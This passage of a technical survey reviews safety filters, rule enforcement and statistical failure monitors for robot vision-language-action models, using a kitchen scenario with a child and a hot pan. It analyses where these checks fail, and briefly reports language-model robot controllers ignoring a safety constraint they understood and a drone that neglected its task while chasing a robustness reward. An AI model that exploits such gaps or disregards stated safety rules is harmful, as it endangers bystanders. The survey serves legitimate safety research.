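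The simulated hazards moved at 5 centimetres a second, a twentieth of the walking child's speed. A hazard moving at the child's speed would travel 25 centimetres between updates, and the barrier has no term for a hazard's velocity. Agarwal therefore treats the lower collision rate as an experimental finding, not a mathematical guarantee.

### Correcting a path before it is finished

A filter that corrects one action at a time can leave the robot stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that the nearest safe action may hold the arm beside an obstacle instead of moving it around. The paper's method keeps the barrier as a strict limit but adds a preference for actions that lead past the obstacle and back to the task.

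Corrections can also take the VLA into positions that its demonstrators never visited. *VLSA* reports that its filter sometimes raised the arm higher than it had usually been in training, after which the VLA behaved erratically and never got back to the target. In a kitchen, the robot might lift the pan clear of the child's head and then move it erratically. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) addresses this problem by collecting more varied demonstrations.

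English and colleagues apply the correction earlier, while the VLA is still generating its movement. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces ten actions at once, over ten rounds of flow matching. After each round, their program adds up the proposed velocities to predict where the gripper would go, and checks the barrier rule between every pair of neighbouring points. If the path breaks the rule, the program finds the smallest correction $\delta$ to the ten actions $\mathbf{a}$ that repairs it:

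$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad B_j(\mathbf a+\delta)\ge(1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}(\mathbf a+\delta),\qquad j=1,\dots,10$$

where $B_j$ is the barrier value at the $j$-th predicted point. The VLA continues from the corrected path, so the remaining rounds can adapt the movement to the detour. If the eighth action would bring the pan too close to the child, the arm can start turning at the first.

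In simulation, this method avoided collisions in 82.8 per cent of SafeLIBERO episodes and completed the task in 81.6 per cent, compared with 77.9 and 68.1 per cent for VLSA. English and colleagues report relative improvements of 6.3 and 19.8 per cent, which correspond to differences of about 5 and 13.5 percentage points.

Even these may be too generous. English and colleagues took the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while their figures for VLSA match those *VLSA* published for a filter that used camera images. Their time limit also seems to have been longer, since *VLSA* stopped most tasks after 300 steps and the new method averaged 342 steps on one group of those tasks. The largest gain was on the longest tasks, where success rose from 43.8 to 76.8 per cent. Early corrections would plausibly help most there, because a robot that passes the same obstacle several times needs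 correcting each time, but extra time may also have contributed.

Even with exact positions, the robot collided in about 17 per cent of episodes. The barrier covers only the gripper, and the program represents each obstacle as a sphere, which can understate the clearance some shapes need.

### Guarding the arm and what it holds

A robot reaching across a table can miss a glass with its gripper but knock it over with its forearm. Agarwal's filter therefore puts five ellipsoids on the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own barrier constraint, but leaves the elbow and upper arm unprotected. In simulations with stationary hazards, the five ellipsoids reduced the collision rate from 31.3 per cent for the gripper alone to 25.2 per cent. The remaining collisions were also milder, with a median disturbance of about 3 centimetres, compared with 15 without a filter. But the robot neither hit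 the hazard nor completed the task in 22 per cent of episodes, up from 1.5 per cent.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, cover the whole robot and any object it is holding. Depth sensors fill a three-dimensional grid that records which cells contain something, and a program then solves Poisson's equation over the free space:

$$\nabla^2 h=f<0\ \text{ in free space},\qquad h=0\ \text{ on the surfaces of obstacles}$$

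The solution behaves like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. It is positive everywhere inside and falls smoothly to zero at the walls, so it can serve as a barrier function for obstacles of any shape. Computing it on a fine grid is slow, taking 262 milliseconds per update with one-centimetre cells across the whole workspace. Using three-centimetre cells for most of the workspace and one-centimetre cells near the task reduced this to 8.5 milliseconds.

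A filter can't check every point on an arm, so this one checks a sample. The researchers space the sample so that every part of the surface is within distance $\varepsilon$ of a checked point, and they enlarge every obstacle by $\varepsilon$. A checked point outside the enlarged obstacle is at least $\varepsilon$ from the real one, so the surface around it can't have entered the obstacle. When the robot picks something up, the program adds points around a volume that contains the object. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the object will stay clear of obstacles if it starts clear, stays inside that volume and doesn't move in the gripper. This means the filter protects the child from the pan's rim and handle as well as from the robot's fingers.

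They compared the method with VLSA in simulation, giving VLSA the correct name of each obstacle instead of having a model identify it.

| Filter | Task completed | No collision | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without protection for the held object | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA cut VLSA's collisions by two-thirds but completed fewer tasks, so the share of safe successes was about the same. For a robot carrying a pan of hot water, the lower collision rate is probably worth the extra failures, as long as the robot fails by standing still with the pan level. Most of the improvement over VLSA came from protecting the held object.

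In principle, a filter that covers the whole robot should prevent every collision. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining 9 per cent to obstacles the sensors never detected, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the way the simulator handles contact. They also ran the filter on a physical Franka FR3 arm, which put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The barrier value stayed positive throughout the trial they plotted, but they don't report how often the system failed. The arm relied on two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, which is probably more sensors than a family would install in a kitchen.

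### More room for a child than for a box

None of these barriers distinguishes a child from a milk carton of the same size. *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Chen and Chandra, 2026) adds this distinction for a wheeled robot, though not for an arm or a VLA. A small vision-language model scores the camera image from 0 to 1 for how strongly the robot should yield to what it shows. The higher the score, the more slowly the robot may use up its margin. In the pan example, $\gamma$ might be 0.1 near the child and 0.4 near the refrigerator, so from the same 5-centimetre margin the robot could move 0.5 centimetres closer to the child or 2 centimetres closer to the refrigerator.

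A geometric limit, based on distance and speed, caps this rate, so a mistaken score of zero can't raise it above that limit. The model takes about 0.16 seconds to respond. While waiting, the controller keeps running 60 times a second on the latest score, and falls back on the geometric limit if that score is more than 1.8 seconds old.

In simulated scenes that differed only in the type of obstacle, the robot left 1.55 metres around a person and 1.14 around a harmless object. With the geometric limit alone, it left 0.96 metres in both cases. The extra room helped when a person walked across the robot's path. The geometric version hit people walking at 0.7 to 0.9 metres a second, while the adaptive one avoided them at speeds up to 0.85. Chen and Chandra also show a physical robot steering around a person, but give no counts.

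The score doesn't measure how badly something could be hurt. It was 0.51 for a person and 0.55 for a hospital bed, and Chen and Chandra defend the bed's higher score by saying that a bed can move. The method also changes only how fast the robot may approach the boundary of the safe region. The boundary doesn't move, so the proof guarantees a child no more distance than a box. To guarantee more, a designer would have to build a larger minimum distance for people into $B$.

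### Testing the premises on a new task

The guarantee is best understood as a conditional argument. Suppose the robot starts in a safe state and the following premises hold:

1. The system has identified every relevant hazard.
2. Its errors about where things are and what shape they have stay within a known bound, and the barrier allows for that bound.
3. Its model of the robot and the surroundings predicts the next state accurately enough.
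4. At every step, the robot has at least one action available that satisfies the barrier rule.

The guarded parts of the robot will therefore not touch the hazards. This guarantee does not depend on how well the VLA has learned the task, which is an advantage over a cost limit that holds only on average over the training scenes. But the premises must hold in every new situation. Suppose a robot that has only carried pans has to drain pasta at the sink, with the child standing on a stool beside it.

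The hazards are now the boiling water leaving the pan and the steam rising from the sink, but VLSA looks for a solid object and would probably name the tap or the child. VLPSA clears the target's bounding box from its map of occupied space so that the robot can reach the target, and a child's hand inside that box would presumably disappear from the map too. Even in familiar simulated scenes, Agarwal's system gave the hazard a plausible but wrong name in 6 of 624 episodes, so it guarded the wrong object. That system could choose from a short list of likely hazards where one was available, but a stranger's kitchen wouldn't come with one.

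Allowing for perception error is simple if developers know its limit. If the estimated margin is 5 centimetres and the error is never more than 2, the filter can treat the margin as 3 and, with $\gamma=0.2$, permit an approach of 0.6 centimetres. The experiments don't establish such a limit. Agarwal's ellipsoids were misplaced by a median of 2.1 centimetres for still hazards and by an average of nearly 5 centimetres when optical flow tracked a moving one. Neither figure shows how large the worst errors are. Steam and a shiny steel sink would probably make the depth readings worse.

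A filter can still be useful despite errors of this size. When Agarwal deliberately moved the ellipsoid 5 centimetres away from a still hazard, the filter kept 73 per cent of its benefit, but the proof no longer applied. Learned filters have a similar weakness. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) found that they worked more reliably when given true obstacle positions than when inferring them from images. With images, collision rates remained high on a grabbing task and a wiping task.

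Even with better perception, a safety filter can fail if its model of motion is wrong. When Agarwal's hazard moved 30 centimetres, the robot collided in 22.4 per cent of episodes using camera estimates and in 18.4 per cent using the hazard's exact shape and movement. Most of the collisions therefore had causes other than perception error, which could include the unguarded elbow and the approximate formula for how the forearm moves. *VLSA* predicts that the gripper will move at a fixed multiple of the commanded velocity, but an arm holding two litres of water may lag behind. The proof in *VLPSA* assumes that whatever the robot holds stays fixed in the gripper. Draining breaks this assumption even if the pan stays fixed, because the water pours out.

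The fourth premise is easy to satisfy when nothing else moves and the arm can stop at once. If the arm stops, the margin $B$ stays the same, so it is still at least $1-\gamma$ times its previous value. If a child leans over the sink, stopping may no longer be enough. With the tap on one side and the wall on the other, the arm may be unable to move away fast enough to keep its distance. Reachability analysis could in principle identify such states in advance, but these filters don't include it.

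The two filters also respond differently when no action satisfies the rule. Agarwal's filter sends the VLA's original command to the motors unchanged, which removes the protection when the danger is greatest. KNOWS stops the arm, which doesn't help if the robot has already tipped the pan and boiling water is running out beside the child.

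## Can rules about the order and timing of actions be enforced?

A control barrier function checks the robot's state one step at a time, but some household rules, such as "turn off the hob before leaving the kitchen", depend on what the robot did earlier. As the robot crosses the doorway, its distances from the walls, the child and the hob are the same whether or not it turned the knob. A designer could add the knob's position to the state and forbid the robot from being outside the kitchen while the hob is on. But a safety filter would then usually hold the robot at the door, because stopping is a smaller correction than going back to turn off the hob.

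Deadlines are harder still to enforce. Suppose the robot has to turn off the hob within two minutes of lifting the pan. It doesn't break the rule until the two minutes are up, even if it has already gone too far away to get back in time.

### Scoring a whole path

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing rules about order and timing. It combines measurable conditions called predicates, such as "the distance to the child is more than 0.3 metres", using "and", "or", "not" and operators for time. "Always", written $G$, requires a condition to hold throughout a stated interval. "Eventually", written $F$, requires it to hold at least once in the interval. "Until", written $U$, requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true.

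Each formula also gives a path a score, called its robustness and written $\rho$. Take the rule "always stay more than 0.3 m from the child", and suppose the robot's distances on three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.35 metres. The margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and "always" takes the smallest, so the score is 0.05 m. A positive score means that the path follows the rule, and a negative score means that it breaks it. "Eventually" takes the largest margin instead, which here would be 0.2 m. "Until" combines the two operations:

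$$\rho(\varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2)=\max_{t'}\ \min\Big\{\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t''\le t'}\rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big\}$$

For the hob, let $\varphi_1$ be "the robot is in the kitchen", scored in metres inside the doorway (negative outside), and let $\varphi_2$ be "the hob is off", scored +1 or −1. A robot that is 2, 1 and 0.4 metres inside on three successive steps, and turns the hob off on the third, scores 0.4. If it instead starts 1 metre inside, goes 1 metre outside, and then comes back to turn the hob off, it scores −1, because returning doesn't undo having left too early.

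The units affect the size of the score but not its sign. The 0.4 is in metres, while the +1 for the hob is an arbitrary code, so a developer who trains a robot to raise the score has to choose how to scale the different quantities relative to each other.

### Ruling out actions that lead to a violation

*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced SafeDec, an early method for enforcing STL rules on a trained robot model. It works on models that assign a probability to each action in a fixed list. Before the robot acts, SafeDec predicts where each action would take the robot and sets that action's probability to zero if the new position would break the rule. In simulated houses, this raised the share of runs that obeyed the rule from 68–78 per cent to 100 per cent, but lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 percentage points. A softer version, which only made unsafe actions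 less likely, usually preserved more task success, but the robot still broke the rule in 4.5 to 20 per cent of runs.

SafeDec checks only one step ahead, so it can enforce "always avoid this area" but not a deadline. (A later version of the paper, *SafeDec*, describes it as a method for navigation models.) *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) extends the idea to rules about order and timing by adding a second policy whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule. For each action $a$ the robot might take now, a program predicts the path that would follow if the second policy took over after that action. The program sets $J(a)=1$ if the whole path, including the steps already taken, has a positive robustness score, and $J(a)=0$ otherwise.

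The method then looks for new action probabilities $\pi$ that stay as close as possible to the model's original ones, $\pi_0$:

$$\min_\pi\ \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a \pi(a)\,J(a)\ \ge\ \delta$$

The quantity being minimised is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The level $\delta$ is the total probability that must go to actions with $J(a)=1$. Solving the problem with a Lagrange multiplier gives new probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{\kappa J(a)}$, where a larger $\kappa$ favours those actions more. Yüksel and Aksaray set $\delta=1$, which means letting $\kappa$ grow without limit. If $S$ is the set of actions with $J(a)=1$, the solution is

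$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}\pi_0(b)}\ \text{ if } a\in S,\qquad \pi^*(a)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a robot in the hall must reach the hob within ten steps and is nine steps away. The model gives probability 0.5 to carrying on down the hall, 0.3 to turning back and 0.2 to pausing. Carrying on would leave nine steps for a journey of ten, so its probability becomes zero. The other two keep their proportions and become 0.6 and 0.4. If the robot pauses, it has nine steps left for a journey of nine, so turning back is the only action allowed at the next step.

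With $\delta=0.9$, the probabilities would be 0.1, 0.54 and 0.36. Because the limit applies separately at each step, compliance over a whole task can be much lower than 90 per cent. If the robot could make an irreversible mistake like this at each of 20 steps, it would avoid all of them only about 12 per cent of the time, since $0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$.

### What the prediction has to get right

Yüksel and Aksaray prove that with $\delta=1$ the robot always satisfies the rule if the second policy could satisfy it from the starting position and the robot moves exactly as predicted. In their proof, if the second policy can still succeed now, its next action belongs to $S$, so $S$ isn't empty. Any action in $S$ leaves the second policy able to succeed, so $S$ isn't empty at the next step either. If the model finishes its task early, the second policy takes over and completes whatever the rule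 still requires.

The experiments ran the models SPOC, FLaRe and PoliFormer in simulated houses. PoliFormer had learned entirely by reinforcement learning. In one test, Yüksel and Aksaray told FLaRe to find an alarm clock and placed one in the bedroom and one in the bathroom. The first rule required the robot to stay out of the bedroom, reach its charger within 150 steps and remain there for ten steps. It charged and then found the clock in the bathroom. The second rule required it to stay out of the bathroom and check the stove before charging. It went to the stove, then the charger, and found the clock in the bedroom.

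The robot satisfied the stove condition by standing at the counter and facing the stove, so the formula would have had a positive score even if the burner had been on.

A larger test required the robot to visit three areas within 180 steps and avoid two others while looking for a laptop. With enforcement, the robot satisfied the rule in all 200 runs of each combination of model and second policy. Without enforcement, it never did, but this is a very weak baseline because the models hadn't been told about the rule. The table shows how often the robot also found the laptop under each of two methods for training the second policy.

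| Model | No enforcement | Funnel-based policy | TGPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

SPOC lost the most, probably because it learned only by imitation and performs badly when the rule takes it to places its demonstrations didn't cover. The program rules out an action if the second policy would fail afterwards, even if a better one could still succeed, so a weaker second policy leaves the model with fewer options.

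The assumptions are hard to meet in a real kitchen. The program needs a map of the walls and large furniture and the location of every area in the rule, and it treats the robot as a point that moves in exact steps of 20 centimetres. The surroundings also have to stay still, so the program can't guarantee the simple rule about keeping 0.3 metres from a child, because the child moves.

Prediction errors matter most when the robot has used up its spare time. Under $J$, any positive score is good enough, so the method lets the robot delay until the last possible step. One slipping wheel could then make it miss the deadline. If no action can still satisfy the rule, the robot follows the second policy anyway, without a guarantee. Compliance with SafeDec's one-step rules fell only slightly when the researchers added errors of about a centimetre and a degree to each step, but they didn't test deadlines.

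The method also needs a finite list of actions. A flow-matching VLA such as $\pi_{0.5}$ generates continuous movements, so there is no list of probabilities to rescale. One alternative is to draw complete movements until one satisfies the rule, which gives the same distribution as rescaling. But *CS-Pi* (2026) points out that this becomes impractically slow when safe movements are rare. If only 1 per cent of the model's movements are safe, it takes 100 draws on average to find one.

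### Giving the formula to the network

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a VLA to follow a formula that it receives as input alongside the camera images and the instruction. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (Kapoor, Vemprala and Kapoor, 2024) had earlier applied a similar idea to a small transformer called PASTEL. PASTEL read formulas as text and satisfied them more often than a version without them, but did worse when a formula named regions that differed from those in training.

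Logic-VLA instead represents a formula as a graph, with a node for each operator and predicate. A separate network turns the graph into extra inputs for $\pi_{0.5}$. Before being connected to the VLA, this network learns to predict the robustness scores of recorded paths, which should teach it what the formulas mean.

The VLA then trains in two stages. First, it imitates 8,886 recorded flights of a simulated drone, each paired with a formula that the flight satisfies. Next, it learns from 13,494 pairs of flights on the same task, where one flight satisfies the formula and the other breaks it. If $\ell^+$ and $\ell^-$ are the model's current imitation losses on the good and bad flights, and $\ell^+_0$ and $\ell^-_0$ are its losses after the first stage, training pushes the following quantity towards a fixed target:

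$$\Delta=\beta\big[(\ell^+_0-\ell^+)-(\ell^-_0-\ell^-)\big]$$

where $\beta$ sets the scale. The quantity rises when the model gets better at reproducing the good flight relative to the bad one. It would also rise if the model got worse at both but lost more on the bad one, so a further penalty applies whenever $\ell^+$ exceeds $\ell^+_0$.

Wang and colleagues tested the drone on six navigation tasks in simulated warehouses. Some formulas came from training, some had familiar structures with new numbers, and some had structures held out of training. Each cell shows how often the drone satisfied the formula, followed by how often it completed the task.

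| Method | Training formulas | New numbers | New structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA without the formula | 41.3%, 90.5% | 50.0%, 93.9% | 56.8%, 89.3% |
| First stage only | 61.7%, 87.2% | 59.5%, 91.2% | 64.5%, 85.2% |
| Imitation plus a reward for robustness | 76.2%, 68.5% | 71.1%, 75.9% | 77.5%, 68.6% |
| Logic-VLA | 82.0%, 89.0% | 74.8%, 92.2% | 82.0%, 87.5% |

Rewarding robustness directly made the drone neglect its task, presumably because raising the robustness score keeps earning reward even after the drone has satisfied the rule. Logic-VLA avoids most of this loss in task performance.

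Its improvement over the VLA without the formula was smaller on new structures (about 25 points) than on training formulas (41 points). It reached 82 per cent on the new structures, about as high as on the training formulas, but the new formulas were easier to satisfy by accident, and the VLA without the formula already satisfied 57 per cent of them. The new structures came from only three templates, built from the same operators as the rest. Every predicate compared the drone's own coordinates with a number, so none of the rules involved a person or an object.

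The experiments test the model only on tasks included in its training. They show that it can apply many new formulas to these tasks, but they don't show that a robot trained to carry pans would follow a formula while draining pasta.

### Enforcing a rule or learning to follow it

With a correct map and exact predictions, enforcement produced no violations in 200 runs per configuration. At run time, Logic-VLA needs neither a map nor a model of the drone's motion, but it broke 18 to 25 per cent of its rules. The experiments used different robots and rules, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a failure rate near one in five would be unacceptable for a rule about a hot hob without some further check.

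Logic-VLA's learned approach makes the rule easier to change. A family could give it a new formula, and the drone could start at once. Yüksel and Aksaray's method also leaves the main model unchanged, but it needs a second policy that can satisfy the new rule, and they trained theirs with reinforcement learning.

The two approaches could work together. If a trained model already puts most of its probability on actions that satisfy the rule, enforcement has less to change. In the rescaling formula, the divergence from the original model is $-\log Z$, where $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted actions, so it falls from 4.6 when $Z$ is 0.01 to about 0.1 when $Z$ is 0.9. A model that has learned the rule would therefore probably lose less task success under enforcement, though neither paper tests this.

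Just telling a capable model a rule is less reliable. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) tested language models that controlled a robot and were given a safety constraint only in words. The models didn't reliably follow the constraint even when they understood it. Giving them ready-made skills for the tasks raised their success rate without making them safer, and GPT-6 Astra with those skills was the least safe combination in the comparison.

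### From a sentence to a formula

SafeDec assumes that roboticists write the rules, since few families could write an STL formula, but earlier researchers had already begun using language models to translate ordinary instructions. In *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024) used linear temporal logic, an older language that can express order but has no built-in clock times or robustness score. Their system, LIMP, turns an instruction into a formula, finds the objects involved in a 3D map, and plans a route that satisfies the formula. On complex instructions about space and order, LIMP succeeded 79 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for language models that planned directly or wrote code.

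*STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-5.4 write a single STL formula for the whole task. The formula separates rules that apply throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle, from goals the robot has to reach in order. The system then splits the task into stages and applies the permanent rules in every stage. A conventional motion planner, not a VLA, controls the arm. If a rule's score falls too low, GPT-5.4 receives the rule's name and the time and size of the violation, then revises the plan.

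In 49 simulated tasks with extra rules, STeP completed the task and obeyed every rule 80 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for SmolVLA, a small VLA, and 20 per cent for a version of STeP without the formulas. The comparison with the version without formulas is more informative, because STeP took exact object positions from the simulator while SmolVLA had to work from images. On rules about timing, STeP succeeded in 73 per cent of tasks and the other two in none.

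STeP still broke at least one rule in 20 per cent of tasks. Its controller weighs the robustness score against other aims, so the formula isn't a strict limit. The controller also looks only 1.6 seconds ahead, so a deadline two minutes away has little effect on the arm's movement until it is almost due. The formula can use only predicates from a fixed library, so someone would have to add a way of measuring steam before STeP could use a rule about it.

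### Rules the user didn't state

People rarely include steps like "and turn off the stove afterwards" in their instructions, because they expect others to know them. *RoboSafe* (2025) tries to supply these unstated rules for planners. Before a task starts, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, generates safety rules about order and timing from the instruction. A program then checks these rules as Python code. Some rules have a trigger, a required response and a maximum number of steps between them. For example, turning on the stove might require turning it off within two steps. Other rules require one action to happen before another, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before switching it on, or require one action to immediately follow another.

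If the planner is about to break one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action, then returns to the original plan. A separate check uses the current scene and stored examples to block actions that are dangerous in context, such as pouring water on a laptop that is switched on.

The researchers tested three planners built on GPT-4o in a simulated home. RoboSafe reduced the share of contextually dangerous instructions the planners carried out from 84 to 5 per cent, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 96 to 89 per cent. It was much less effective against hazards that develop over time, where the share of safe plans rose from 10 to only 37 per cent. RoboSafe also counts planner steps rather than seconds. Two steps might take ten seconds or ten minutes, and a pan could boil dry in ten minutes.

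### When the formula is wrong

Enforcement makes a robot follow a formula even when the formula is wrong. Suppose a language model translates the hob rule as "eventually the hob is off, and eventually the robot is outside". This allows the robot to leave first and come back later to turn off the hob. A monitor that calculates the score during the task would report no violation.

A grammar check wouldn't find the mistake, because the formula is properly formed. RoboSafe has a similar gap. It adds a contextual rule to its memory if the code runs without errors, so a mistaken rule that runs can influence later decisions.

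*SELP* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) has a language model translate each instruction into a formula several times, groups the formulas that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group. This should remove occasional errors, but it can't help if the model mistranslates the instruction the same way most of the time.

LIMP uses a fixed procedure to translate the structure of the formula back into English, so the user can correct it before the robot moves. The mistaken hob rule would read something like "at some point turn off the hob, and at some point leave the kitchen". A user who reads this quickly might not notice that the order is missing. Quartey and colleagues left this check out of their main experiments, so the 79 per cent success rate doesn't show how much it helps.

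Scoring a few example paths with the formula would be a more concrete test. The path on which the robot left the kitchen and came back to turn off the hob scores −1 under the correct rule but +1 under the mistaken one. A program could show the family a short animation of that path and ask whether it should be allowed. They could answer without any knowledge of logic.

Such tests are better at finding a wrong operator than a wrong number. Before a program can enforce a line in a robot constitution such as "move slowly near humans", the line has to be translated into a speed and a distance. A wrong distance is hard to spot because a path that passes 0.35 metres from a child looks much like one that passes at 0.5 metres. Whether 0.3 metres is enough also depends on what the robot is carrying.

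## Can the chance of an unsafe action be bounded statistically?

Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate on similar new cases within a chosen limit. Unlike a barrier function's guarantee, it doesn't depend on knowing where things are and how they move, and unlike enforcing a rule about order or timing, it doesn't need a map.

### A threshold from 99 past cases

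Suppose a developer has recordings of 99 runs in which the robot carried the pan safely, and a program has given each run a score for how alarming it looked. The developer wants an alarm that goes off in no more than 5 per cent of safe runs. With $N$ cases and an error budget $\varepsilon$, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil=\lceil 100\times 0.95\rceil=95$$

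where the brackets mean rounding up. The alarm goes off if a new run scores higher than the 95th smallest score.

This works if the next safe run is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that the 100 runs were equally likely to come in any order. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5 per cent.

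This argument holds however poorly the score separates safe runs from dangerous ones. Random scores would satisfy the same bound, but the alarm would then catch only about 5 per cent of the dangerous runs. The developer calibrated the alarm on safe runs, so the bound limits false alarms but not missed dangers.

Like a limit on average cost, the 5 per cent is an average over kitchens. If a child is present in one run out of ten, the alarm could go off wrongly in 1 per cent of the runs without a child and 41 per cent of the runs with one. The 5 per cent is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With 99 cases, the true rate for a particular set typically differs from 5 per cent by about two percentage points.

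Smaller error budgets need more data. A budget of 5 per cent needs at least 19 cases, and a budget of one in a thousand needs at least 999.

### Detecting failure inside the network

*SAFE* (2025) applies this method to a VLA's internal features. At each prediction, the researchers take a vector $e_t$ from the VLA's last layer, before the VLA converts it into an action. A small network $g$ turns each vector into a number, and the failure score adds these up:

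$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. Training uses recorded runs, each with a single label for success or failure. It pushes every term towards 1 in failed runs and towards 0 in successful ones, so nobody has to mark the moment when things went wrong. Another version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps.

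Since the score grows during a run, the threshold has to change with time. The threshold is a curve calibrated on successful runs so that the score of a new successful run should stay below it from start to finish with probability $1-\varepsilon$.

The tests used tasks the detector had not trained on and three VLAs: OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST. In simulation, a failed run scored higher than a successful one in about 78 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50. The best alternative method reached 74 per cent. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each prediction.

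The results on a physical Franka arm were weaker. The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a lid on a pot, and held out three tasks at a time. The detector ranked runs correctly in 86.8 per cent of comparisons on familiar tasks but only 64.2 per cent on held-out ones. The researchers suggest that failures on these more varied tasks have less in common.

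In one simulated test, the detector flagged 40 per cent of the failures after a single time step. Usually nothing has gone wrong by then, so the detector may partly be recognising difficult starting positions. The labels record only whether the robot completed its task, so training would lower the detector's score for a run in which the robot delivered the pan but splashed the child.

### Refusing every option

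An alarm during a run may come too late, so *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold before each movement and lets the robot abstain. It builds on a common technique in which a VLA proposes several candidate actions and a program picks the best. Without the option to abstain, the robot executes one of the candidates even if all of them are bad. In simulated tabletop tasks with eight candidates, the action chosen this way broke a force limit in 8.6 per cent of decisions.

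A statistical bound needs a score for how likely an action is to be unsafe. The technique already produces two possible scores, the VLA's confidence in the chosen action and the disagreement between candidates, but neither worked. Their correlations with violations were close to zero, at −0.05 and −0.01, while both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise used to create the candidates.

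The way the researchers made the candidates explains this. Candidate $k$ is the VLA's original action $a_0$ plus noise, $a_k=a_0+\sigma\xi_k$, where $\xi_k$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the amount (it is not the squeezing function in *SAFE*). The difference between two candidates is therefore

$$a_j-a_k=\sigma(\xi_j-\xi_k)$$

The original action cancels out, so the disagreement contains no information about the scene or how the VLA interprets it. Doubling the noise doubles the disagreement, whether the kitchen is empty or a child is standing beside the pan. When the researchers instead drew candidates from the VLA's own action probabilities, the correlation with the sampling setting fell to about 0.4, and the signals became somewhat informative about violations.

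Singh and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict violations from camera features, the robot's position, the proposed action and the identity of the task. The robot acts only if the predicted risk $s$ is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. Calibration chooses the largest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\big[s_i\le\tau\ \text{and}\ v_i=1\big]\ \le\ \varepsilon-\frac{1}{n+1}$$

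where $v_i=1$ marks an unsafe action and the sum counts the unsafe actions that the threshold would let through. (The paper's formula asks for the smallest $\tau$, which would block everything and must be a slip.) With 75 calibration decisions and a 5 per cent budget, the threshold may let through at most two.

This rule limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, but the limit claimed in the paper's theorem is on their share of the actions the robot executes. If a robot makes 100 decisions and executes 20 actions, four of them unsafe, the rate is 4 per cent by the first measure and 20 per cent by the second. The proof doesn't account for this difference, so the experiments are better evidence for the claim than the theorem is.

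The researchers repeatedly divided their data at random into training, calibration and test sets. In 86 per cent of these splits, no more than 5 per cent of the executed actions were unsafe. The median unsafe share was 2.7 per cent, and the robot acted in 78 per cent of decisions. Sampling error probably explains some of the splits that exceeded 5 per cent. If a test set also had 75 decisions and the robot acted in 58 of them, three unsafe actions would be enough to exceed that limit.

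An ordinary threshold, chosen on separate data without a guarantee, did almost as well on average, with 3.4 per cent of executed actions unsafe compared with 3.1 per cent for BOKBO in the same test. But its unsafe rate ranged up to 14.3 per cent across splits, while BOKBO's ranged up to 6.1 per cent. The conformal rule may therefore help mainly by avoiding badly chosen thresholds.

The researchers also tested four changes between calibration and use.

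| Change | Splits within the 5% limit | Median unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 2.7% |
| Higher temperature setting | 81% | 4.1% |
| Five objects not used in calibration | 78% | 3.8% |
| A different set of tasks | 79% | 4.4% |
| More noise than in calibration | 34% | 8.7% |

The abstract says that the bound held under four shifts, but in these results it held under three and failed under one. Even under those three, about a fifth of the splits exceeded the limit.

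A harder test left three of the ten tasks out of the predictor's training. The median unsafe shares on those tasks were 5.2, 5.7 and 9.4 per cent, all above the limit. The paper counts the first two as successes because the bound held in 74 and 71 per cent of splits. But if the unsafe share stayed within the limit in most splits, its median couldn't be above the limit, so at least one set of figures must be wrong.

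On familiar tasks, setting a separate threshold for each task raised the share of splits in which the worst task stayed within the limit from 71 to 93 per cent. But this needs at least 19 calibration decisions per task, so it can't help with a task the robot has never practised.

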